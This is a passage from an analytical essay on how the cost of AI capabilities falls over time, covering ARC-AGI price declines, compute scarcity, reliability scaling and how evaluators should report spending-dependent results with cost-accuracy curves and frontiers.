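Every wait was shorter than the formula gives, even if costs are assumed to fall 50-fold a year. The four rows correspond to yearly factors of about 80, 160, 390 and 2,400. In 2024, a forecaster who assumed a 10-fold yearly fall would have expected AI to match the human price of $5 in three years, but it took at most 14 months. ARC Prize did better at the time, advising readers to plan for competition with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

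Costs did not fall with every later model. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.0% for 67 cents with low reasoning effort and at 92.5% for $2.33 with maximum effort. Both settings cost more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored lower. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% in July, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders.

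By then, top scores on the benchmark were close to the maximum. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores without costs, ten entries from June to November 2026 each scored 98.5%. Small models had also caught up with the o3 preview's score of 87.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose name indicates 27 billion parameters, matched it in August.

### Why most prices probably fall more slowly

The 390-fold fall is far above the 5- to 13-fold range that researchers have measured for whole benchmark runs, partly because the starting price of $4,560 was unusually high. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* describes the preview as using close to the maximum resources on the benchmark. The preview's capability curve was already rather flat at that level, as 172 times as much computing power had added only 11.8 points, or 5.3 points per tenfold increase.

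When a curve is that flat, a modest improvement in the model cuts the price of a high score enormously. If a new model scores Δ points higher at every budget, and the old curve gains m points per tenfold increase in spending, the price of the old top score falls by a factor of

10^(Δ/m)

With m at 5.3, a model that is 10 points better makes the old top score almost 80 times cheaper, even if token prices stay the same. The fall in cost on ARC-AGI-1 came mostly from better models rather than lower token prices. The expensive o3 run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, at $80 per million. At that price, the $11.64 that GPT-5.2 Pro spent per puzzle would buy only about 146,000 tokens.

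The starting price is also an estimate. OpenAI never sold the preview, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, so ARC Prize had to use another model's prices. In November 2025, the *Addendum* still gave $200 a puzzle for the cheaper o3 run. In December, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's prices, which lowered the estimate for the same run to $26. On the older prices, the expensive run would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle, and the fall to GPT-5.2 Pro would have been about 2,900-fold. On the newer prices, the rate for the cheaper run is less extreme, at about 80-fold a year, close to what Emberson and Roodman found for newly reached scores.

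Developers also worked unusually hard on these puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores for their new models that year, and that 1,455 teams entered its public contest. It believes that models have become overfitted to the benchmark, intentionally or not. The private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, so training on plenty of public material gives a model an advantage it wouldn't have on an unfamiliar task. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, referring to green and magenta, although its instructions contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. ARC Prize can't tell how much this helped.

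Even before o3, purpose-built programs could achieve good scores cheaply. In December 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could solve 81% of a separate private set. But 1,455 teams competed in that contest, and a company that wants its contracts reviewed can't expect similar competition to lower the cost of that work.

The cost of a high score also fell quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. At the end of 2025, the best verified system scored 54% at about $31 a puzzle. The company Poetiq built it on Gemini 3 Pro, and it cost about 38 times as much as that model alone, which scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle. Within about three months, the next version of the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77% at 96 cents a puzzle.

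These cases give a lower limit on how long a cost barrier lasts. A barrier of several hundredfold can disappear in a year when the task is short, developers care about the score, and the first success relied on brute force. For agents' longer work, a fall in cost of 5- to 13-fold a year is a more sensible starting point, though still unconfirmed.

### When no budget buys the capability

The formula applies only if C is finite. If no system can do the task at any price, the wait depends on when someone builds a better model.

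On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize argues that no amount of extra computing power would have taken GPT-4 to o3's results. A score of 87.5% was not available at any price until about five years after the benchmark's introduction, and it became affordable about a year later. A forecast based only on the price decline would have missed most of the delay.

Even at $4,560 a puzzle, with 1,024 samples each, o3 left about 9% of the 400 public puzzles unsolved, including some that people find straightforward. Later models solved nearly all the puzzles, so the ones o3 missed needed a better model rather than a larger budget for o3.

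The wait can also be short. In spring 2026, the leading models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the static puzzles with interactive games that year. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, released in April, and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a simple standard scaffold and close to 100% in one that preserved its earlier reasoning, a gain that no rate of price decline would have predicted.

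### When the price stops falling

Token prices don't always fall. Zhu's index of them was flat in the first half of 2026, and a chip shortage could raise them.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all served one large open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. It calculates how long the chips need for arithmetic and for moving data to and from memory, then corrects the results against 111 real test runs. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. Agents' requests are more like the longer ones because they include long histories.

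Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing about 10-fold a year, judging by the number of tokens that Google and other providers process. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply for the longest requests. These chips make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the shortfall would be smaller. The demand figures are rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from large models.

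Epoch AI more recently estimated that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This narrows the gap, but supply is still growing more slowly than demand. If both trends continued, demand would roughly double each year relative to supply, although rising prices would limit some of that demand.

If better models and software cut the computing power a task needs by a factor e each year, while scarcity raises the price of computing power by a factor r each year, the price of the task falls by a factor f = e/r each year. If e is 10 and r is 2, a hundredfold gap takes 2.9 years to close instead of 2.0. The barrier becomes permanent only if the price of computing power keeps rising as fast as efficiency improves, which is hard to imagine for long because high prices also fund new chips and more efficient software.

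Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that soon match today's best. A shortage would therefore mostly prolong the wait for the newest capabilities. It can also lead to rationing. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours, and token prices don't reflect the barrier a user faces after running out of quota.

### Costs outside inference

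The formula also fails if much of the cost isn't for inference. Suppose a task needs $1,000 of inference and then ten minutes of a person's time, costing $20, to check the result. If only inference gets cheaper, a user with a budget of B has to wait until inference costs B − $20. At f = 10, a user with $30 waits two years, whereas the original formula, applied to the total of $1,020, would give about a year and a half. A user with $20 or less can never afford the task unless checking gets cheaper too.

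Most of the money in METR's speedrun test went to experiments, so free tokens would have cut the cost of most runs by no more than about 30%. The price of processor time also falls, but more slowly than the price of a given level of model performance.

ARC Prize argues that today's reasoning systems can reliably automate a field only if the model knows enough about it and the answers can be verified. Collecting that knowledge and building a checker is expensive, specialised work that comes before the first task. A checker that costs $200,000 adds $2 per task over 100,000 tasks but $200 per task over 1,000. Large users can therefore get past the cost barrier years before small ones, even at the same price per token. ARC Prize suspects that many, perhaps most, of the problems AI could in principle automate still cost more than society is willing to pay. It expects costs to fall, but thinks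 existing technology will take another five to ten years to spread, even in business alone.

### When the user needs very high reliability

The highest scores on ARC-AGI-1 leave about one puzzle in 70 unsolved. That is better than the human testers did, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that makes thousands of payments a day. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of barrier can last much longer.

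They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the second developer's effective computing power also grows, but more slowly. Let P be performance as a function of effective computing power, which starts at E for both and grows by factors of b and a a year, with b larger than a. The gap after t years is

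P(b^t · E) − P(a^t · E)

Fogelson and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks to zero whenever P has an upper limit, as a benchmark score does at 100%. If P has no upper limit, then at least for curves that behave regularly, the gap closes only when P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Their framework extends to inference budgets, so a capability measured on a scale with an upper limit eventually spreads to people with small budgets, while on an unlimited scale the biggest spender usually stays ahead.

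Reliability can be measured as a success rate, which can't exceed 100%, or as a number of nines (two for 99%, three for 99.9%), which has no limit. Under a standard scaling law for training, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much effective computing power. Adding a nine means cutting errors tenfold, which takes about 3 million times as much. If a fixed budget buys ten times as much effective computing power each year, each additional nine takes about six and a half years.

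That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the derivation treats every token as an independent chance of a fatal error, while agents can notice and correct their mistakes. A good checker helps even more. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent attempts, allowing a second attempt raises its success rate to about 99%, and a third raises it to about 99.9%. The slow progress applies most clearly to work where nobody can catch an error in time.

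Fogelson and colleagues also give a formula for the length of task that an agent can complete. If a task has n steps, each of which fails with a small probability ε, and the whole must succeed with probability q, then

n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

Raising the required success rate q from 50% to 99% makes the longest feasible task 69 times shorter. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. If time horizons double every four months, reaching 99% on ten-hour tasks takes about two years. That pace would require halving the error per step every four months, much faster than the scaling law allows with plausible growth in computing power. Recent progress on long tasks must therefore have come largely from other sources, such as better training for agentic tasks, and forecasts of reliability depend heavily on whether those sources keep producing gains.

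A similar difficulty arises when success depends on beating a rival. Any smartphone can now run a chess program that defeats the world champion, so cost is no longer a barrier to beating people, but beating the best program still requires outspending its owner. When the best bid takes the whole contract, the capability that won last year may be worth nothing, however cheap it has become.

### What a delay is worth

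While a cost barrier lasts, only people with enough money can use the capability. The full 100-puzzle o3 test would have cost $456,000 at list prices, which a large company or a government could afford but most individuals couldn't. Fogelson and colleagues warn that those who can pay for the strongest systems may be able to dictate the terms on which others use them and keep much of the profit. If the capability has a natural ceiling, this advantage is temporary, and a company that invests in it should consider how much it can earn before the price falls.

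For dangerous capabilities, the same head start can protect people. Defenders who can spend 100 times as much as attackers have 2.9 years to prepare if the price falls 5-fold a year, but only about nine months if it falls 390-fold a year, as it did for ARC-AGI-1. Software companies can use that time to find and repair their own weaknesses with the expensive system, and regulators can decide who should have access. The head start helps only if defenders finish before attackers can afford the system. A company can often repair a program in weeks, but replacing old equipment in a hospital may take years.

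The cautious assumption about f therefore depends on the user. A company whose business plan depends on cheaper agents should assume that prices will fall slowly, so that it survives if they fall more slowly than hoped. A regulator who relies on high prices to keep most people from using a dangerous capability should assume that prices will fall quickly.

Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to export controls on chips. If harm depends on crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a known software vulnerability, then controls only delay a rival whose chips and algorithms keep improving. If harm depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or how fast, controls can keep a rival with less computing power behind for as long as they work. They add that they can't tell from their framework whether cheaper capabilities favour attackers or defenders, because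 the two sides may need different skills.

In some fields, cost already gives little protection. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, which many criminals could afford. Protection there has to come mostly from safeguards in the model and limits on who may use it.

A cost barrier also gives people time to prepare only once someone has discovered the capability. ARC Prize published o3's result when it still cost $4,560 a puzzle, so readers had about a year to prepare. If ARC Prize had spent no more than $5 a puzzle, the amount it paid people to solve one, it might not have seen such a score until almost anyone could afford it.

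## How to report results that depend on spending

Researchers asked for costs to be reported alongside scores well before agents could use millions of tokens. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations must control for cost, because a developer can often raise an agent's accuracy just by calling the model repeatedly. They ran each agent five times on HumanEval's 164 coding exercises and compared its mean accuracy with its mean total cost. They concluded that many leading agents were needlessly complex and expensive.

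The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applied the same idea to a range of benchmarks. Its tables give the cost and accuracy of each combination of model and scaffold, and mark the agents with the best accuracy for their cost. However, the listed accuracy comes from each agent's best run, so agents with more runs look better than they are. If an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three runs will be about 2.5 points above its average, and the best of ten about 4.6 points.

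In 2026, calls to report cost grew into calls to report a whole curve. Noam Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, that single numbers hide trends in capability and safety. He proposed that evaluators plot performance against computing power. He also wants developers' preparedness frameworks, the rules that tie safeguards to measured capabilities, to account for realistic use of large budgets.

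McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should state every choice in their protocol and compare generations of models over the same range of budgets. They want results at both large and small budgets, since large ones show what a well-funded user could achieve and small ones show what almost anyone could. AISI now reports reach and reliability at each budget, so that readers can tell whether a model is weak or the test stopped too early.

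Most published results report what an agent spent but not how its success changes with spending. ARC Prize gives a cost per puzzle with many of its scores, and several benchmarks from 2026 list dollars or tokens next to accuracy, but usually as one point per agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with people on AI research tasks, where the threshold is the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. A pass doesn't show whether the agent would also have passed with a tenth of the money.

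### Which number answers which question

The two invented agents from the first section show why no single number is enough. Agent A scores 30%, 42%, 45% and 45% at $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 a task. Agent B scores 10%, 30%, 55% and 70% at the same spending levels.

A buyer with a set budget needs only the score at that budget. A score at a single budget is also enough when every agent's curve flattens early, because the choice of budget then hardly matters. Someone who tracks prices instead needs to know how much it costs to reach a fixed score.

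An evaluator deciding whether to continue testing at higher spending needs to know the slope of the curve. Between $100 and $1,000, A gains nothing and B gains 15 points, so only B's results give a reason to try $10,000. Near 100%, the number of nines (two for 99%, three for 99.9%) is a better scale than percentage points.

A buyer who can choose the budget needs a score net of cost. If a solved task is worth V dollars, spending x on it gives an expected net value of V · s(x) − x. Dividing by V turns this into a score:

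s(x) − x/V

The table applies the formula to both agents, each at whichever of the four budgets suits it best.

| Value of a solved task | A: best budget | A: net score | B: best budget | B: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | 32% | $10 | 20% |
| $1,000 | $10 | 41% | $100 | 45% |
| $10,000 | $100 | 44% | $1,000 | 60% |

A is the better agent for $100 tasks, and B for more valuable ones. Since V differs between users, an evaluator should publish the curve and let readers plug in their own V.

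If an agent outperforms people at every budget, it has no expenditure horizon, but the two can still be compared by the ratio of their costs at an equal score.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

One agent dominates another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of these measures. The agents that no other agent dominates form the cost-accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

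*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 tasks with patient data, such as finding tumour tissue on a pathology slide or auditing a hospital database for errors. Each agent made one scored attempt per task. Three of the six are on the frontier. The last column of the table compares each of these three with the agent in the row above.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost per extra success |
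|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | $119.65 | $3.86 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | $136.15 | $3.58 | $2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | $353.89 | $8.23 | $43.55 |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 38 tasks but cost more than Sonnet 5.5, so Sonnet dominates it.

Opus 5.5 costs an average of $8.23 per success, but most of the tasks it solved could have been solved for far less. Switching from Sonnet to Opus adds five successes for an extra $217.74, or about $44 each. A user who values a solved task at $20 should therefore choose Sonnet, even though $20 is well above Opus's average cost per success.

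Users can also combine agents. Kapoor and colleagues point out that someone who sends each task to one of two agents at random can reach any point on the straight line between them. With $200, a user could send 29% of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Sonnet, and expect about 39.5 successes. GPT-6 Sol is on the frontier, but a user could expect to do better by running Sonnet on only some of the tasks. For the $119.65 that Sol cost, Sonnet could attempt 66 of the 75 tasks and solve about 33, two more than Sol solved.

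A lead of five tasks is weak evidence that Opus is better than Sonnet. In the most favourable case, Opus solved every task that Sonnet did, plus five more. Even then, if two equally good agents get different results on exactly five tasks, all five will favour the same agent one time in 16. If the two models differed on more than five tasks, the evidence is weaker. The $44 is even less certain, because it would be $109 if the true lead were two tasks and $22 if it were ten.

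Liu and colleagues scored the answers automatically, mostly against hidden labels or rules, but a hospital would need someone to check them. If this took ten minutes per task at $120 an hour, checking all 75 tasks would add $1,500 to each agent's bill and bring the cost per success to about $43 for both. If checking cost more than that, Opus would be cheaper per success.

### A scatter of agents is not a capability curve

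A frontier connects different products. It helps a buyer choose between them, but it doesn't show how any one of them would perform with a larger budget.

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of models and scaffolds on 500 software tasks, such as adapting a program to a new version of a library. It plots scores against tokens with a smoothed trend, which rises at first, then flattens or falls, and concludes that longer runs don't reliably help.

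The trend could slope downwards even if every agent benefited from more tokens. Suppose a strong agent solves 50% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 60% with 8 million, while a weak one solves 25% and 35%. If the strong agent usually finishes within 2 million tokens and the weak one continues to 8 million, the scatter plot shows only the strong agent at 50% and the weak one at 35%. It therefore slopes downwards, although both agents gain 10 points from the larger budget.

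The chart does support Chen and colleagues' other conclusion, that a more expensive agent isn't necessarily better. They also accept that more budget can help a strong model in a good scaffold, but their data can't show how much, because measuring that requires running the same agent at several budgets.

*Learn2Play Bench* reports that Opus 5 scored 81.8 in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and 74.5 in the open-source OpenCode, and that it cost less in Claude Code. Claude Code is the better scaffold for Opus 5, so a line through these two points would wrongly suggest that the model gets better when it spends less.

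The same mistake can affect policy. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that spending on inference doesn't completely undermine rules based on the computing power used in training, partly because performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every release period. But that trend combines results from different models. When McFadyen and colleagues followed six models individually on TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens.

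Even a curve for one agent may show something other than capability. Simhadri sorted each agent's finished tasks from cheapest to most expensive and counted how many a total budget would cover. The resulting curves show how unevenly costs are spread over the tasks. They aren't capability curves, because no agent ran under a spending limit and no user knows in advance which tasks will be cheap.

### A fixed budget and all attempts

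A score from runs with a fixed budget isn't comparable with a count of every problem a model has ever solved. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. It reportedly solved five across all attempts.

Both figures can be correct. Five is the number of problems Astra solved at least once with an unspecified amount of spending, while two is what a user gets for a stated price. Another model that solved three problems under the $300 limit would have done better than Astra on the only comparable test, but would rank below it in a table that listed Astra's five. Epoch AI could make the five a point on Astra's curve by publishing the number of attempts and their total cost, including the attempts on problems Astra never solved.

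Mixing best results with averages causes the same confusion within a single set of runs. In *Learn2Play Bench*, agents play each game several times. Opus 5.5 scored 80.1 on its best episode in each trial and 61.0 on average over all episodes, while GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2 and 56.1. Opus 5.5 is ahead on both measures, but a table could make Astra look better by comparing its best-episode score with Opus's average.

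### A model report

The table shows what an evaluator could report about the invented Agent B, using GPT-6 Astra's prices from autumn 2026. For simplicity, every run at the top budget spends the full $1,000.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact versions of the model and scaffold, and the reasoning effort |
| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks, five runs each |
| Budget range | $1 to $1,000 a task, in separate runs, with the agent told its budget |
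| Scores | 10% at $1, 30% at $10, 55% at $100, 70% at $1,000 |
| Tokens per run at $1,000 | 600 million read from the cache, 16 million written to it, 4 million of output |
| Prices | $1, $12.50 and $50 per million for those three kinds |
| Attempts and selection | One attempt per run; the last answer counts |
| Feedback | None, apart from tests the agent writes itself |
| End of the curve | Still rising, by 15 points over the last tenfold increase |
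| Uncertainty | 70% ± 9 points, from the limited number of tasks |
| Human cost | $20 to check each result; $1,920 for a person to do the task |
| Affordability | 70% for $100 a task between late 2027 and mid-2028, as estimated in December 2026 |

Token counts broken down by kind let a reader recalculate the bill when prices change. At $1,000, B spends 60% on re-reading its cached history, so halving the cache price would cut the bill by 30%. A reader given only the total of 620 million tokens could not calculate this.

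Readers need the rows on attempts and feedback to interpret the 70%. The same agent might score much higher with oracle feedback, or if any correct answer in a run counted. The row on the end of the curve shows that 70% is a minimum, in line with McFadyen and colleagues' plateau test. The evaluator should also report what stopped the runs.

Including the check, B costs $1,020 per attempt and about $1,460 per success, which is 76% of what a person would charge. This assumes that the check catches every wrong answer and that a user can try again after a failure.

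The affordability estimate uses the delay formula from the ARC-AGI section. If the price falls 5- to 13-fold a year, it takes between 11 and 17 months to drop from $1,000 to $100. The estimate should include its date, because it becomes obsolete quickly, and the assumed rate of price decline, because nobody has confirmed that long agent tasks get cheaper this fast. It is the least certain line in the report, but without it readers may assume that a price of $1,000 a task will be a lasting obstacle.

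### The cost of testing at large budgets

The main objection to such reports is that they are expensive. Running one agent five times on each of 100 tasks, at $1,000 per run, would cost $500,000. Real tests have cost less. McFadyen and colleagues' runs on SWE-Bench Pro could use at most 30 billion tokens per model, which would cost about $25,500 at the 85 cents per million tokens that AISI paid for Claude Opus on its simulated networks. A government institute can afford that, but many university groups can't, especially for a dozen models.

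McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge the expense but consider wide ranges necessary, because an evaluator can't otherwise tell whether success has stopped rising or only paused. An evaluator who counts only the first correct answer can save money by ending each run as soon as one appears. If 55% of Agent B's runs succeed for $100 or less, only the other 45% need to continue towards $1,000, and the maximum cost falls from $500,000 to about $250,000. Testing a quarter of the tasks would cut the cost to a quarter but double the margin of error to about 18 points.

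An evaluator who only wants to know which of two agents is better may also be able to stop early. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) describes a system that decides from the results so far whether they support a comparison, more tasks are needed, or it should report no verdict. A stopping rule like this has to allow for repeated checks, because an evaluator who checks the results after every task and stops as soon as one agent seems clearly ahead will declare too many false winners.

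AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model complete new tasks. The time people need for a task can be used to make a first guess at this minimum, though AISI has tested this only on hacking and software tasks.

Predicting the expensive end of the curve from cheap runs would save the most money. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists it as an open question. Prediction is difficult because gains can slow. AlphaCode reached 34.2% with a million samples, below the 37.2% expected from extending its earlier gains in a straight line. Agents on long tasks can depart from the trend much more abruptly, as GLM-5.2 did when it stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack.

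How much an evaluator should spend depends on how much harm a wrong forecast would do. A company that pays $2 for each processed invoice has no use for the curve beyond $2. If a model might help someone attack a hospital, it may be worth spending half a million dollars to find out before an attacker does.
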